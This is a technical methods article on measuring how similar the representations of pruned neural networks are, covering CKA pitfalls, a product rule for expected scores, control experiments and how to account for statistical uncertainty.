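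Those changes were deliberate, but something similar can happen when one network has strong private activity. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained networks under a penalty for resembling an earlier network. They point out that a network could evade the penalty by keeping the old solution and adding strong, irrelevant activity in other directions. With enough of this activity, CKA approaches zero even though the network retains the entire old solution.

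Suppose A has 20 directions with variance 1, and B has the same 20 plus another 20 with variance 3. Their CKA is 0.32. If pruning removes B's extra directions, CKA rises to 1. This fits the explanation Sirikova and Chan suggest for a rise, but the whole increase comes from the loss of B's private activity, and the shared part is unchanged.

Researchers can use linear prediction to tell these changes apart. In this example, B's activations predict A's perfectly both before and after pruning, while A's activations explain 25% of the variance in B's before pruning and 100% afterwards. Researchers should fit the predictor on some images and test it on others, because a layer with more units than images can fit almost anything. If prediction accuracy stays the same in both directions while CKA changes, the change is probably in weighting.

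CKA can also stay high when it should fall. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compared measures by deleting principal directions from representations, among other tests. CKA was insensitive to moderate differences, while Procrustes did well on most of the tests. Klabunde and colleagues describe an experiment closer to pruning. Deleting units from image classifiers changed their behaviour, and both CKA and Procrustes tracked those changes better than CCA did.

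### Agreement on categories

Two image classifiers may agree that dogs differ from cars but on little else. *Dogs aren't Cars*, a winning entry in a representational alignment challenge at ICLR 2026, argues that CKA mixes agreement about the differences between categories with other kinds of agreement. When the images cover many categories, the differences between categories dominate the score, so any two competent classifiers look alike.

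Suppose half of the variance in each of two networks separates categories and has an effective dimension of 20. The other half separates images within a category and has an effective dimension of 200. If the category parts match perfectly and the within-category parts are unrelated, CKA is 0.91 with unlimited images. If pruning then halves the within-category variance in both networks, CKA rises to 0.98, even though the networks share no more structure than before.

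In *Dogs aren't Cars*, the models with the lowest capacity had the highest CKA. The paper proposes "capacity-forced convergence" as the explanation. A small model has too little capacity to develop its own way of representing details, so it relies on the categories that every competent classifier must separate. When the comparison used only photographs of dog breeds, the agreement on broad categories disappeared and the differences between architectures became visible.

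Pruning lowers capacity too, so it might make two networks more alike for the same reason. The parallel is closest when the networks retrain after pruning, because they have to relearn the task with fewer weights. In a one-shot test the networks don't retrain, so the score would rise only if deleting small weights damaged the details within categories more than the categories themselves. That is plausible, but *Dogs aren't Cars* compares different models, not pruned copies, and Kornblith and colleagues found that wider networks are more alike, which suggests that lowering capacity would make networks less alike.

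Neighbour overlap has the same weakness. Sirikova and Chan's 2,000 images include about ten from each of 200 classes. If two networks place images of the same class together but arrange them in unrelated ways, the overlap is 1 at k = 9, because each image's nine nearest neighbours are the other nine in its class. At k = 5 the overlap is still 5/9, or 0.56, far above the baseline of 0.0025 for unrelated networks.

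To check for this effect, a researcher can subtract each class's mean activation from the activations for its images and calculate CKA on what is left. Another option is to shuffle images only within their own class, a type of restricted shuffle that Gröger and colleagues recommend for grouped data. In the example with a CKA of 0.91, this shuffle would not change the score, so the calibrated score would be about zero. If the ordinary curve rises at moderate sparsity but the within-class curve does not, pruning has made categories more prominent without making the networks more similar on individual images.

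Comparing closely related classes, such as dog breeds, is also useful, but it is less strict than the within-class comparison because ImageNet classifiers learn to separate breeds too.

### Dead and duplicate units

A dead unit gives the same activation for every image, so it contributes nothing once CKA subtracts the mean. Units that die under pruning therefore don't distort the CKA score by themselves. Other measures need more care because a dead unit has no correlation with anything, and whether the mean in CCA counts it depends on the software. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) avoids the problem because, before calculating any scores, it deletes units that never fire on the test images.

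Nearly dead units are a bigger problem if the researcher scales every unit to variance 1, as in the check for unequal shrinkage, because a unit whose activations barely vary after pruning then counts as much as any other. The researcher can exclude these units by setting a minimum variance based on the unpruned network.

Duplicates change CKA because they multiply variance. If a layer has three copies of a unit, the direction they represent has three times the variance and nine times the weight in CKA. In the toy example with four photographs, each network has a shared cat-or-dog unit and a private one for coat or posture:

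| Copies of the shared unit in each network | Copies of the private unit in each network | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 |

If pruning removes two of the three shared copies from both networks, CKA drops from 0.9 to 0.5. If it removes two of the three private copies, CKA rises from 0.1 to 0.5. In both cases the networks can still make every distinction they made before.

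A researcher can easily find near-copies by correlating every pair of units within a layer, then replace each group that correlates above, say, 0.95 with one unit of average variance and recalculate CKA. Linear prediction is another check, because a second copy of a unit adds no information to the predictor.

Redundancy also affects how robust a feature seems. Suppose a unit in one network receives a signal through a single weight of 1, and a unit in another receives it through ten weights of 0.1 from ten identical units. Both receive the same total input. Pruning every weight below 0.2 deletes the ten small weights and leaves the large one, so only the second unit loses the signal. The loss is real, but it reflects how the second network stored the signal and doesn't mean the small weights were surplus.

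### Features packed into shared units

A network may represent more features than it has units. In this arrangement, called superposition, each feature is a pattern across many units, and each unit contributes to many features. The network can still distinguish the features if only a few are active at once.

Superposition can hide agreement. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, studied two systems that contain exactly the same F features but pack them into m units in independent, random ways. When the features are uncorrelated and equally strong, CKA is approximately

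m / (m + F)

Two networks that pack the same 1,000 features into 100 units would have a similarity score of about 0.09. If each image activates only about ten features, theory suggests that a number of units on the order of 10 × ln(1,000/10), or 46, is enough to recover them all. The networks could therefore share all 1,000 features despite the low score.

Liu and colleagues also found that two systems that shared only some of their features could score higher than two that shared all of them, if the second pair packed its features more tightly. CKA can therefore rise during pruning as shared features disappear. Suppose pruning leaves both networks with the same 200 of the original 1,000 features. The formula then gives 0.33, more than three times the original score, although the networks share a fifth as many features. If pruning instead silences half of the units but leaves all the features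 recoverable, the score falls to about 0.05.

These figures come from a deliberately simple model. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, two networks with the same design and training data probably don't pack their features completely independently, and real features often occur together. The formula shows that packing can raise or lower CKA, but not by how much in a pruned ResNet.

The usual way to unpack features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Longon and colleagues tested this method on small artificial networks with 64 known features. Networks trained from different starting weights packed the same features differently, and almost no unit had a counterpart with a matching score of 0.5 or more. Comparing the autoencoders' features instead of the units raised the agreement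 sharply in networks with 16 or 32 units but lowered it in networks with only 8, perhaps because those networks shared few features.

Liu and colleagues also compared the vision models DINO and CLIP. For most pairs of layers, sparse features from one model predicted the other's activations better than the raw activations did. This is weaker evidence than the artificial networks provide, because Liu and colleagues trained the autoencoders for both models together, partly to rebuild one model's activations from the other's features. That training may explain some of the improvement, so it is hard to say how much hidden agreement existed beforehand.

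In a pruning test, sparse autoencoders are best used only at a few sparsity levels where the ordinary measures disagree. An autoencoder trained on the unpruned network may fail on pruned activations just because they differ from the activations it was trained on, so each level needs a new one. Autoencoders trained on the same data can also learn different features, so several training runs are needed. Longon and colleagues use autoencoders with random weights as a control, to check that any improvement doesn't come only from having more dimensions and fewer active features. Linear prediction can't replace sparse autoencoders, because superposition lowers its scores as well as CKA's.

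### Similarity that comes from the images

Two networks that receive the same images may have similar representations because the images resemble each other. Bangachev and colleagues found that the inputs also matter for text, with language models and text-embedding models agreeing more on common words than on rare ones.

Pruning can raise the part of the similarity score that comes from the images themselves. If it damages what the networks learned about objects but preserves information about brightness and colour, both networks will increasingly group images by brightness. The similarity score between them may then rise even as their learned structure disappears. Falling accuracy together with rising similarity to the raw images would be a warning sign.

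Shuffling can't remove this effect because it breaks the link between each network and the images as well as the link between the two networks. Similarity that comes from the images therefore counts as real. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration brought the score to zero when unrelated random networks received the same inputs, but those inputs were random numbers, without the bright backgrounds or dominant colours that can make two networks' representations similar.

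A partial solution is to remove the images' contribution by regression, as Cui and colleagues do in the earlier work that Gröger and colleagues cite. In the simplest form, the researcher makes a third similarity table from the images themselves, using pixels or simple properties such as average colour. Let a and b be the CKA scores of the two networks with this table, and s their score with each other. After removing the part of each network's table that the image table predicts, the remaining similarity is

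(s − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Suppose s is 0.6 before pruning and each network has a similarity of 0.7 to the images. The remaining similarity is 0.22. If pruning raises s to 0.7 and both image similarities to 0.8, the remaining similarity falls to 0.17. The ordinary similarity score rises even though the networks have less in common beyond what comes from the images.

The result depends on what the third table contains. Pixels capture brightness and layout but miss texture and many simple shapes, so some similarity inherited from the images will stay in the score. The correction can also remove too much, because both networks may have learned to use colour. An untrained network of the same design is a better reference, since it shows how much similarity the architecture passes on from the images before training.

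## Controls and a rule for reading the result

Suppose the similarity between two networks falls from 0.60 to 0.55 after pruning, and the checks for a moving baseline, outlying images and broad categories find no problems. Whether 0.55 is high or low depends on how much pruning changed each network. Such a small fall is uninformative if neither network changed much, but surprising if both changed a great deal. A researcher therefore needs an expected value to compare the score with, and control experiments to show what else could change it.

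### Pruning the four-photograph example

In the four-photograph example, networks A and B share a cat-or-dog unit and each has one private unit. With all units equally strong, cross-model CKA is 0.50.

Pruning more often weakens a signal than deletes it. Suppose it halves the private unit's activations in both networks. The private directions then have a quarter of their former variance and a sixteenth of their former weight in CKA, so the cross-model score rises to 1/(1 + 1/16) = 0.94. If pruning instead halves the shared unit's activations in both networks, the score falls to (1/16)/(1 + 1/16) = 0.06.

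Self-similarity is (1 + 1/4)/√(2 × (1 + 1/16)) = 0.86 in both cases, so it again does not distinguish the two outcomes. But it measures how far each network has moved from its original, which is needed to calculate the expected value.

### The product rule

The following rule does not come from the pruning literature, but it takes only a few lines to derive. CKA is the cosine of the angle between two centered tables of image-by-image similarities. Scale every table to length 1 and call the unpruned ones K_A and K_B. Let S₀ be the CKA between the unpruned networks, and r_A and r_B the two self-similarities. A's table after pruning is then

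r_A·K_A + √(1 − r_A²)·D_A

where D_A is the drift, the part of the new table at right angles to the old one. B's table has the same form. Multiplying the two gives S₀·r_A·r_B plus three terms, which contain the overlap of A's drift with B's original, of B's drift with A's original, and of the two drifts with each other. If each network drifts in a direction unrelated to the other network and to its drift, all three terms are zero and the expected score is

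S = S₀·r_A·r_B

With an original similarity of 0.60 and self-similarities of 0.85 and 0.80, the expected score is 0.41. An observed score of 0.55 is well above that, though below the original 0.60.

The rule also holds when pruning removes directions regardless of whether they are shared. Suppose each network has 100 equally strong directions, 60 of them shared, and each loses a random half. Both self-similarities are 0.71. Each network keeps 50 directions, and on average 15 shared directions survive in both, so the CKA between the pruned networks is 0.30, which equals 0.60 × 0.71 × 0.71.

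Neighbour overlap follows the same rule when k is small compared with the number of images. If two networks share six of an image's ten nearest neighbours, and pruning independently preserves 85% of one list and 80% of the other, about four shared neighbours remain. Debiased CKA is also a cosine, and it is preferable here because ordinary CKA gives even unrelated drifts some positive overlap.

### Comparing a pruned network with an unpruned one

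A score above the product rule could mean either that shared structure survived pruning better than the rest, or that pruning changed both networks in the same way. Comparing pruned A with unpruned B, and unpruned A with pruned B, helps distinguish these explanations. The expected values for these crossed comparisons are S₀·r_A and S₀·r_B.

To see the difference, we can photograph each of the four animals twice, once against a light background and once against a dark one. The original networks ignore the background. Suppose pruning leaves their units intact but makes both networks respond to the background, with twice the variance of any other unit. The last row of the table shows the result. Expected values are in brackets.

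| Change in both networks | Self-similarity | Both pruned | Pruned A, unpruned B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.50 (0.50) |
| Private unit halved | 0.86 | 0.94 (0.37) | 0.69 (0.43) |
| Shared unit halved | 0.86 | 0.06 (0.37) | 0.17 (0.43) |
| Both begin to respond to the background | 0.58 | 0.83 (0.17) | 0.29 (0.29) |

When A loses its private structure through pruning, its score against the original B rises from 0.50 to 0.69. When both networks instead drift towards the common background, the score between the pruned networks rises almost as much, but the crossed score, between pruned A and the original B, falls exactly as expected for an unrelated drift.

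The contributions can be separated exactly. If x_A is the crossed score for pruned A and x_B the one for pruned B, then

S − S₀·r_A·r_B = r_B(x_A − S₀·r_A) + r_A(x_B − S₀·r_B) + overlap of the two drifts

In the example with an observed score of 0.55, the excess is 0.14. If the crossed scores are 0.59 and 0.56, against expected values of 0.51 and 0.48, the first two terms account for 0.13 of the excess. If the crossed scores equal their expected values, the entire excess comes from the networks drifting in similar ways. Some overlap between drifts is normal. For example, when both private units are halved, the overlap accounts for 0.13 of an excess of 0.57, because both tables shift their weight towards species.

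The crossed scores also rise if pruning pushes both networks towards something the originals already had in common, such as brightness or broad categories, so the within-class and image-regression checks are still necessary. The crossed comparison takes very little extra work, since it only adds the unpruned networks to the pairings the researcher already calculates.

### Random masks

The idea of a robust core implies that shared structure depends mainly on the large weights. A score above the product rule is not enough to show this. Kornblith and colleagues found that trained networks mainly share their strongest directions, and strong directions may survive almost any kind of damage. Testing the idea therefore requires comparing pruning with other damage of a similar size.

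One possible control is to keep the number of surviving weights in each layer but choose the survivors at random. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, used this kind of shuffle to test whether pruning methods pick out particular weights or only set a good proportion for each layer. Shuffling did not lower accuracy for methods that prune before training, but it did for magnitude pruning after training, so the choice of individual weights matters there. *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020) introduced the same operation as "layerwise rearrange", and *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) still uses it as one of its checks.

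In the first two of these studies, the networks trained after the shuffle. Without training, a random mask does far more damage than magnitude pruning at the same sparsity. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve, the smallest 40% account for about 4% of the sum of squared weights, while a random 40% account for 40%. A random mask that removes only 4% of the weights is therefore a fairer comparison for pruning the smallest 40%.

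Plotting cross-model similarity against r_A·r_B instead of sparsity makes it easier to compare different kinds of damage. On this plot, the product rule is a straight line from the origin with slope S₀. If magnitude pruning lies above the random masks, the small weights contribute less to the shared structure, relative to the private structure, than a random sample of weights does.

Matching the size of each deleted weight would be even better. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) does this for a targeted set of 1,000 weights in a language model. It sorts the weights in each matrix into ten bins by magnitude, then draws as many untargeted weights from each bin as there are targeted ones. Magnitude pruning rules out this control because it deletes every weight below the threshold, which leaves no untargeted weights in the lowest bins.

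A plain shuffle can also damage a network by leaving some units almost disconnected. Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, rewired small trained classifiers in seven ways. Accuracy on an easy task stayed high only when every unit kept its numbers of positive and negative connections and every connection kept its sign. This suggests adding a shuffle that keeps the number of surviving weights into and out of each unit. If this shuffle gives the same similarity curve as magnitude pruning, the curve depends mainly on which units pruning thins out, rather than on the individual weights.

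### Noise of equal size

Adding noise tests whether the similarity would have survived any small change to the weights. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) gives a suitable formula:

W′ = W + ε·Δ/‖Δ‖

Here W is a weight matrix and Δ is a matrix of the same shape with random entries drawn from a normal distribution. Dividing by the norm of Δ makes the norm of the change exactly ε. For the pruning test, ε should equal the norm of the weights that pruning deleted from that layer. If the weights are normally distributed, this is about 19% of the layer's norm at 40% sparsity and 59% at 80%.

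If noise and pruning give the same curve, the pruning result is not specific to removing small weights. Noise tends to increase the variance of activations and pruning tends to reduce it, which complicates the comparison. Networks with batch normalization therefore need the same recalibration after both.

A useful control is to delete the largest weights first. If the weights are normally distributed, the largest 0.3% account for about as much of their total squared length as the smallest 40%. If the networks share a core in their large weights, removing that 0.3% should lower cross-model similarity further below the value given by the product rule than removing the small weights does. *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* (2026) applied smallest-first, largest-first and random pruning, as well as noise, to the same trained networks. It measured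 accuracy, but the design would work equally well with similarity scores.

### Untrained networks

Two networks with random weights can respond to images in similar ways because of their architecture alone. In *To Align or Not To Align*, Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026) found that neighbour overlap between untrained vision models predicted the overlap between their trained versions, with a correlation of 0.69 across 21 pairs of model families. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) supports using random networks as controls more generally, because several common measures of feature interpretability gave surprisingly similar results for trained and random transformers.

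Pruning a pair of untrained networks shows how much of the curve's shape arises without learning. A global threshold would prune their layers in different proportions from those of the trained networks, so each untrained network should have the same per-layer sparsity as its trained counterpart.

An untrained pair of networks can have a higher CKA than a trained pair. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, untrained versions of the language models Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5-base had a CKA of 0.81 to 0.82 in their middle layers, while the trained versions had 0.013 to 0.015. Neighbour overlap was instead higher for the trained versions, at 0.18 to 0.30 compared with 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained ones. The paper attributes the reversal to a few very large activations in the trained models. The comparison used only 24 pairs of concepts, so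 the upward bias of ordinary CKA in small samples may also have inflated the untrained score. The untrained control therefore needs both debiased CKA and a neighbour measure.

How the untrained network is prepared also matters. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation*, revisited a finding that an untrained convolutional network matched activity in the primary visual cortex better than a trained one. Most of the advantage came from a response pattern common to all trials. Removing that pattern cut the advantage from 0.030 to 0.005 in one dataset. Leutenegger also tested two kinds of untrained network. One kept its batch-normalization statistics at their starting values, and the other set them from 50 batches of images. The second kind suits the pruning test better because the starting values don't describe the network's actual activations.

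### Networks that differ only in their seed

The random seed sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. For two networks that differ only in their seed, the curve shows how pruning affects their similarity when architecture, data and training recipe are the same.

Without this control, a researcher cannot tell why the curve for two different architectures rises or falls. Sirikova and Chan suggest that pruning removes weights specific to each training run, but they compared ResNet-18 with ResNet-50, which also differ in depth and width. Comparing several ResNet-18s trained from different seeds would test the suggestion directly.

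*FlowGenesis* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for networks that change size during training. On CIFAR-10, CKA between networks that started at different sizes ranged from 0.628 to 0.651. This overlapped with the range for networks that differed only in seed, so starting size seemed to add little difference beyond that caused by the seed.

The networks have to come from separate training runs, because rerunning the analysis on the same two networks would hide most of the variation that matters. A similar limit applies in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, where Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) broke down the similarity table of each of 162 vision models into 50 components and measured how often each component recurred in other models. As a ceiling, they used the agreement between repeated breakdowns of the same model, which had a median of 0.84. They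 note that retraining the models would probably give a lower ceiling.

Shuffling the images, as in the calibration described earlier, rules out only chance similarity. Two networks that merely drifted in similar ways would still pass, so this control is a minimum requirement.

### Uncertainty over images

A different sample of images would give slightly different scores. Each image is compared with every other in the similarity table, so the images don't contribute independently and the usual standard error formula does not apply. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, use a bootstrap. They repeatedly draw a new set of the same size from the images, with replacement, and recalculate the score. Some images appear more than once in each draw, so the comparison has to exclude entries that pair an image with itself.

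For debiased CKA, drawing random halves of the image set without replacement avoids duplicates. The spread of the scores across halves approximates the standard error for the full set. This method doesn't suit neighbour overlap, because that score changes with the number of images.

The researcher should use the same draw for every network and sparsity level. Taking the difference between the observed score and the product rule's prediction within each draw will then cancel much of the variation that affects both. If the conclusion is meant to cover new classes as well as new photographs, each draw should select whole classes.

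### Uncertainty over networks

Testing a pair of networks on more images does not increase the number of pairs in the sample. Leutenegger makes the equivalent point about intervals from three people's brain scans, which describe variation between images rather than the population of people.

The same applies to repeated random masks or noise draws. *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (2026) averages five noise draws within each trained network and treats the 20 independently trained networks in each condition as the sample. Jankowski and colleagues trained 100 networks and reported medians and interquartile ranges. Training that many ImageNet models is rarely practical, but a few pairs are enough for a simple test. If there is no real effect, each pair's score is equally likely to lie above or below its expected value.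 With five independent pairs, the chance that all five lie above it is 1 in 32, or about 3%. With four pairs, it is 1 in 16, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

Scores for pairs that share a network aren't independent. Seven networks form 21 pairs, as in Sirikova and Chan's analysis, and each network appears in six of them, so one unusual network would shift six scores together. Suppose each network in a pair contributes a third of the variance in the scores, and their particular combination contributes the remaining third. The average over all 21 pairs is then only about as precise as an average over five independent pairs, and a standard error that ignores the overlap is about half as large as it should be.

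The cleanest solution is to use each network once, which takes ten networks for five pairs. Another is to resample networks instead of pairs, leaving out any pair of a network with itself. *FlowGenesis* averages the scores for each model before calculating group statistics. Leaving out whole families of models is a harder test than random resampling. When Mahner and colleagues kept a random fifth of their models, the ranking correlated at 0.97 with the original, but the correlation dropped to 0.83 when they excluded entire families.

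A conclusion about new images and new networks requires both kinds of uncertainty. Schütt and colleagues show that resampling both at once counts the noise three times. Their correction combines three bootstrap variances:

variance = 2(V_images + V_networks) − V_both

If the variance is 2 when only images are resampled, 5 when only networks are resampled, and 8 when both are, the corrected variance is 6. The formula assumes that the networks, or disjoint pairs of them, are independent.

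### From pattern to conclusion

In the table, "above" and "below" mean that a value is above or below the one expected from the product rule, consistently across independent pairs and by more than the uncertainty over images. The conclusions apply only to the images, layers and similarity measure in the experiment.

| Both networks pruned | One network pruned | Controls | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
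| Close to original | Close to original | Self-similarities near 1 | Pruning was too mild to test anything |
| As expected | As expected | Any | No sign that shared structure is more robust or more fragile than the rest |
| Above | Above | Random masks and noise give lower scores at equal r_A·r_B; untrained pair shows no such excess | Learned shared structure outlasted private structure and depends less on small weights |
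| Above | Above | Noise or random masks give the same curve | Shared structure withstands damage in general; no specific link to large weights |
| Above | Above | Untrained pair shows a similar excess | Architecture or images may explain the result |
| Above | As expected or below | Any | The networks drifted alike; no evidence of a robust core |
| Below | Below | Random masks and noise give higher scores at equal r_A·r_B | Shared structure depends more on small weights than private structure does |
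| Below for different architectures, not for seed pairs | Same pattern | Similar self-similarities | What the architectures share is more fragile than what separate training runs share |

Accuracy, before and after repair, qualifies any of these conclusions.

A report of the test should state:

- how many independently trained networks it used, and which pairs share a network;
- the prunable weights, the sparsity of each layer and any repair;
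- the images, layers and similarity measures, with the null baseline;
- accuracy, both self-similarities, both crossed scores and the cross-model score at every sparsity level;
- the controls, with the number of random draws for each;
- whether the intervals cover images, networks or both;
- which of these choices came before the first look at the curves.

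## Published results: pruned networks against their originals

Most published studies of pruned representations compare a pruned network with its original. They report the self-similarity scores needed for the product rule and show how strongly these scores depend on the measure, the layer and any retraining.

### Convolutional networks pruned and retrained

In December 2020, Ansuini and colleagues compared three convolutional networks with their pruned versions. VGG16 and a small ResNet designed for fast training classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and a smaller VGG read digits in SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. The researchers pruned each network globally over 20 rounds to about 98.5% sparsity, retraining the remaining weights after every round with the original learning-rate schedule. They ran this sequence 20 times for VGG16 and five times for each of the other two, always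 starting from the same trained network for each design. The averages therefore reflect variation in retraining but not variation between original networks.

The pruned networks stayed accurate. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose above the original's in the early rounds of pruning, peaked with about 10% of the weights left and then slowly declined. On SVHN, accuracy tended to fall as pruning continued, perhaps because the smaller network had little spare capacity.

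Besides SVCCA, PWCCA and CKA, the researchers used normalized Bures similarity (NBS), which in its standard form equals the Procrustes similarity N. The table gives the approximate lowest similarity to the original network in any layer at any stage of pruning.

| Measure | VGG16 on CIFAR-10 | ResNet on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| PWCCA | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| NBS | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| CKA | 0.75 | 0.90 |

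The measures also differed on where the change happened. In VGG16, SVCCA started high, fell to just above 0.3 around the third of five blocks and rose back to more than 0.9 at the output. CKA declined slowly from the first layers towards the output and never fell below 0.75. We would conclude from SVCCA alone that pruning had largely replaced the middle of the network, and from CKA alone that the middle had barely changed.

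### Why SVCCA and CKA disagreed

SVCCA gives equal weight to each of the top directions that together explain 99% of the variance, while CKA gives weak directions very little weight, so their scores can differ widely. Consider a hypothetical layer with 100 directions, thirty with variance 5 and seventy with variance 1. Suppose that pruning and retraining preserve the thirty strong directions exactly and replace the weak ones with unrelated directions of the same strength. CKA is then (30 × 25)/(30 × 25 + 70), or 0.91, and NBS is 150/220, or 0.68. SVCCA is only about 0.31, because most of the directions it averages have changed.

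These three values are close to what Ansuini and colleagues found in the middle of VGG16, so it is plausible that the pruned network kept its strong directions and changed many weak ones. But that doesn't explain the measured PWCCA, which fell to 0.32, slightly below SVCCA. PWCCA gives strong directions somewhat more weight and would be 0.49 in the example.

The shape of the matrices may partly explain the gap. For SVCCA and PWCCA, the researchers treated each position in a convolutional grid as a separate row, so 5,000 images give 320,000 rows and 256 columns in the third block of VGG16. They mention doing the same for CKA and NBS only as something to try later, so they apparently used one row per image for these two measures, which gives 5,000 rows and 16,384 columns. Both the formula and the data layout therefore differed, and we can't tell how much of the gap came from each.

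The high CKA scores are less likely to be due to chance. Even if both representations had an effective dimension of 500, the score expected by chance with 5,000 images would be only about 0.09.

### What retraining does to these scores

Retraining makes it hard to use the 2020 results to test what the original weights support. VGG16 first trained for 160 epochs, or passes through the data. If every pruning round repeated that schedule, the sparsest version trained for another 3,200 epochs. Training for that long could move the representation away from the original even without pruning. To check for this, the study would have needed an unpruned copy trained for just as long.

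*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) shows how much an unpruned, fine-tuned control can matter. It examined DeiT-III, a vision transformer, after pruning with Wanda to 70% sparsity and, separately, after gentle fine-tuning with no pruning. The fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, but it changed most measures at least as much as the pruning did. On a measure of how well single units in one layer discriminate between classes, the standardized effect was −2.29 for fine-tuning and +0.65 for pruning. Although these were not CKA scores, retraining alone could also account for differences in any comparison of a retrained network with its original.

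The earlier study by Ansuini and colleagues, from February 2020, used weight rewinding, but its SVCCA results were comparable to those in the December study, where the weights kept their trained values. If discarding most of what the weights had learned makes little difference to the score, the score probably depends more on the starting point and the data than on what survived pruning. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different networks.

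### Accuracy and CKA without retraining

Sirikova and Chan's self-similarity results from January 2026 are closer to what the pruning test requires. They applied global magnitude pruning to several vision models and measured both accuracy and CKA with the original on 2,000 ImageNetV2 photographs. They do not mention retraining. CKA often stayed above 0.8 at 40% sparsity, while accuracy often fell much more steeply, with the steepest drops in the transformers ViT-Tiny and DeiT-Tiny. They conclude that accuracy is more sensitive to pruning than representational structure, and that this structure is resilient and spread over many parameters.

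The measurements are believable, but the conclusion compares two quantities with different scales. CKA is a cosine, so at 0.8 the original network's similarity table accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the squared length of the pruned network's table, and drift accounts for the other 36%. At 0.7, drift accounts for 51%. A CKA of 0.8 therefore does not mean that 80% of the structure is intact. A second network trained from another seed would give a more useful reference point. If its CKA with the original were also 0.8, the pruned network would be, by this measure, as far from the original as a separately trained network.

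Sirikova and Chan also describe self-similarity and accuracy as strongly correlated during pruning. That is nearly unavoidable, because both fall as sparsity rises.

Accuracy can fall while CKA stays high for several reasons. One is signal collapse, and the study does not describe any repair of the activations. Another is rotation of the activations, which can change the classifier's predictions but does not change CKA. As Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Understanding Robustness Lottery*, a classifier's prediction depends on the length of the activation vector in the last hidden layer and on its angle to a fixed direction for each class. For example, with two units in that layer and four classes, the class directions could point right, up, left and down. The predictions are all correct when each image's activations point in the direction of its class. If damage to earlier layers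 then rotated every activation vector by 90 degrees, every prediction would be wrong, but CKA would still be 1.

Pruning is unlikely to rotate a layer so neatly, but smaller shifts relative to the class directions could have a similar but milder effect. Global pruning may also delete weights from the classifier, which changes predictions without changing any hidden representation. A researcher can test for both by freezing the pruned network and training a new linear classifier on its last hidden layer. If accuracy recovers, the layer still separates the classes and only the old classifier has failed.

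The choice of images probably widened the gap between CKA and accuracy. About fifty of the roughly 200 animal classes are dog breeds. Since differences between broad categories can dominate CKA, a pruned network could confuse many breeds and still have a high CKA score.

Averaging over layers can also hide damage. *HEART-VIT* (2025) removed attention heads and image tokens from the larger transformers ViT-B and DeiT-B, and found that CKA with the original fell steadily with depth. Deleting small weights is a different kind of pruning, but if it has a similar effect, the average CKA over layers will be higher than the CKA at the layer the classifier uses.

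*HEART-VIT* also found larger shifts in DeiT-B than in ViT-B and attributed them to DeiT's training, in which the model learns partly from another network's outputs. Sirikova and Chan saw accuracy fall steeply in both of their small transformers, so this training difference is unlikely to be the main cause there.

### The interpolation barrier

Sirikova and Chan also blended each original network with its pruned version in varying proportions and measured the accuracy of the blends. For the vision transformers at 40% sparsity, the drop in accuracy, or "barrier", was more than 40 percentage points, while average CKA stayed above 0.7. They take this as evidence that a network's function is more brittle than its representations and occupies a narrow region of weight space.

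It helps to write out what the blends are. If θ is the original set of weights and θˢ the pruned set, the blend is

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ + αθˢ

Without retraining, the weights that survive pruning are identical in both networks, so they stay the same for every α. The deleted weights are zero in θˢ, so the blend multiplies their original values by 1 − α. The path therefore only shrinks the small weights to zero, ending at the pruned network whose accuracy the researchers had already measured.

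Sirikova and Chan define the barrier as the "minimum accuracy drop" along the path from the original network to the pruned one. Taken literally, this would always be zero, because the path starts at the original network, so they presumably mean the drop from the original accuracy to the lowest accuracy on the path. That drop can't be smaller than the pruned network's accuracy loss. If accuracy declines steadily along the path, the two are equal, and the barrier curve repeats the accuracy curve.

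The usual definition makes some allowance for the endpoints. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) subtracts the average error of the two endpoints from the highest error on the path. This works when both endpoints perform about equally well, a condition that *BUMP* (2026) includes in its definition. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) warns that when two models perform very differently, the absence of a barrier does not mean that the blends perform well. With one good and one bad endpoint, even the usual definition can report a barrier where accuracy only declines. Suppose that the original has 70% accuracy and the pruned network 30%:

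| Accuracy along the path | Drop from the original | Usual barrier | Dip below the worse endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines steadily to 30% | 40 points | 20 points | 0 points |
| Falls to 20%, then recovers to 30% | 50 points | 30 points | 10 points |

Only the last column shows what the path adds to the accuracy curve. Sirikova and Chan do not describe correcting for the accuracy lost at the endpoint, so the barrier of over 40 points may largely reflect that same loss. It is therefore not independent evidence that function is more brittle than representation.

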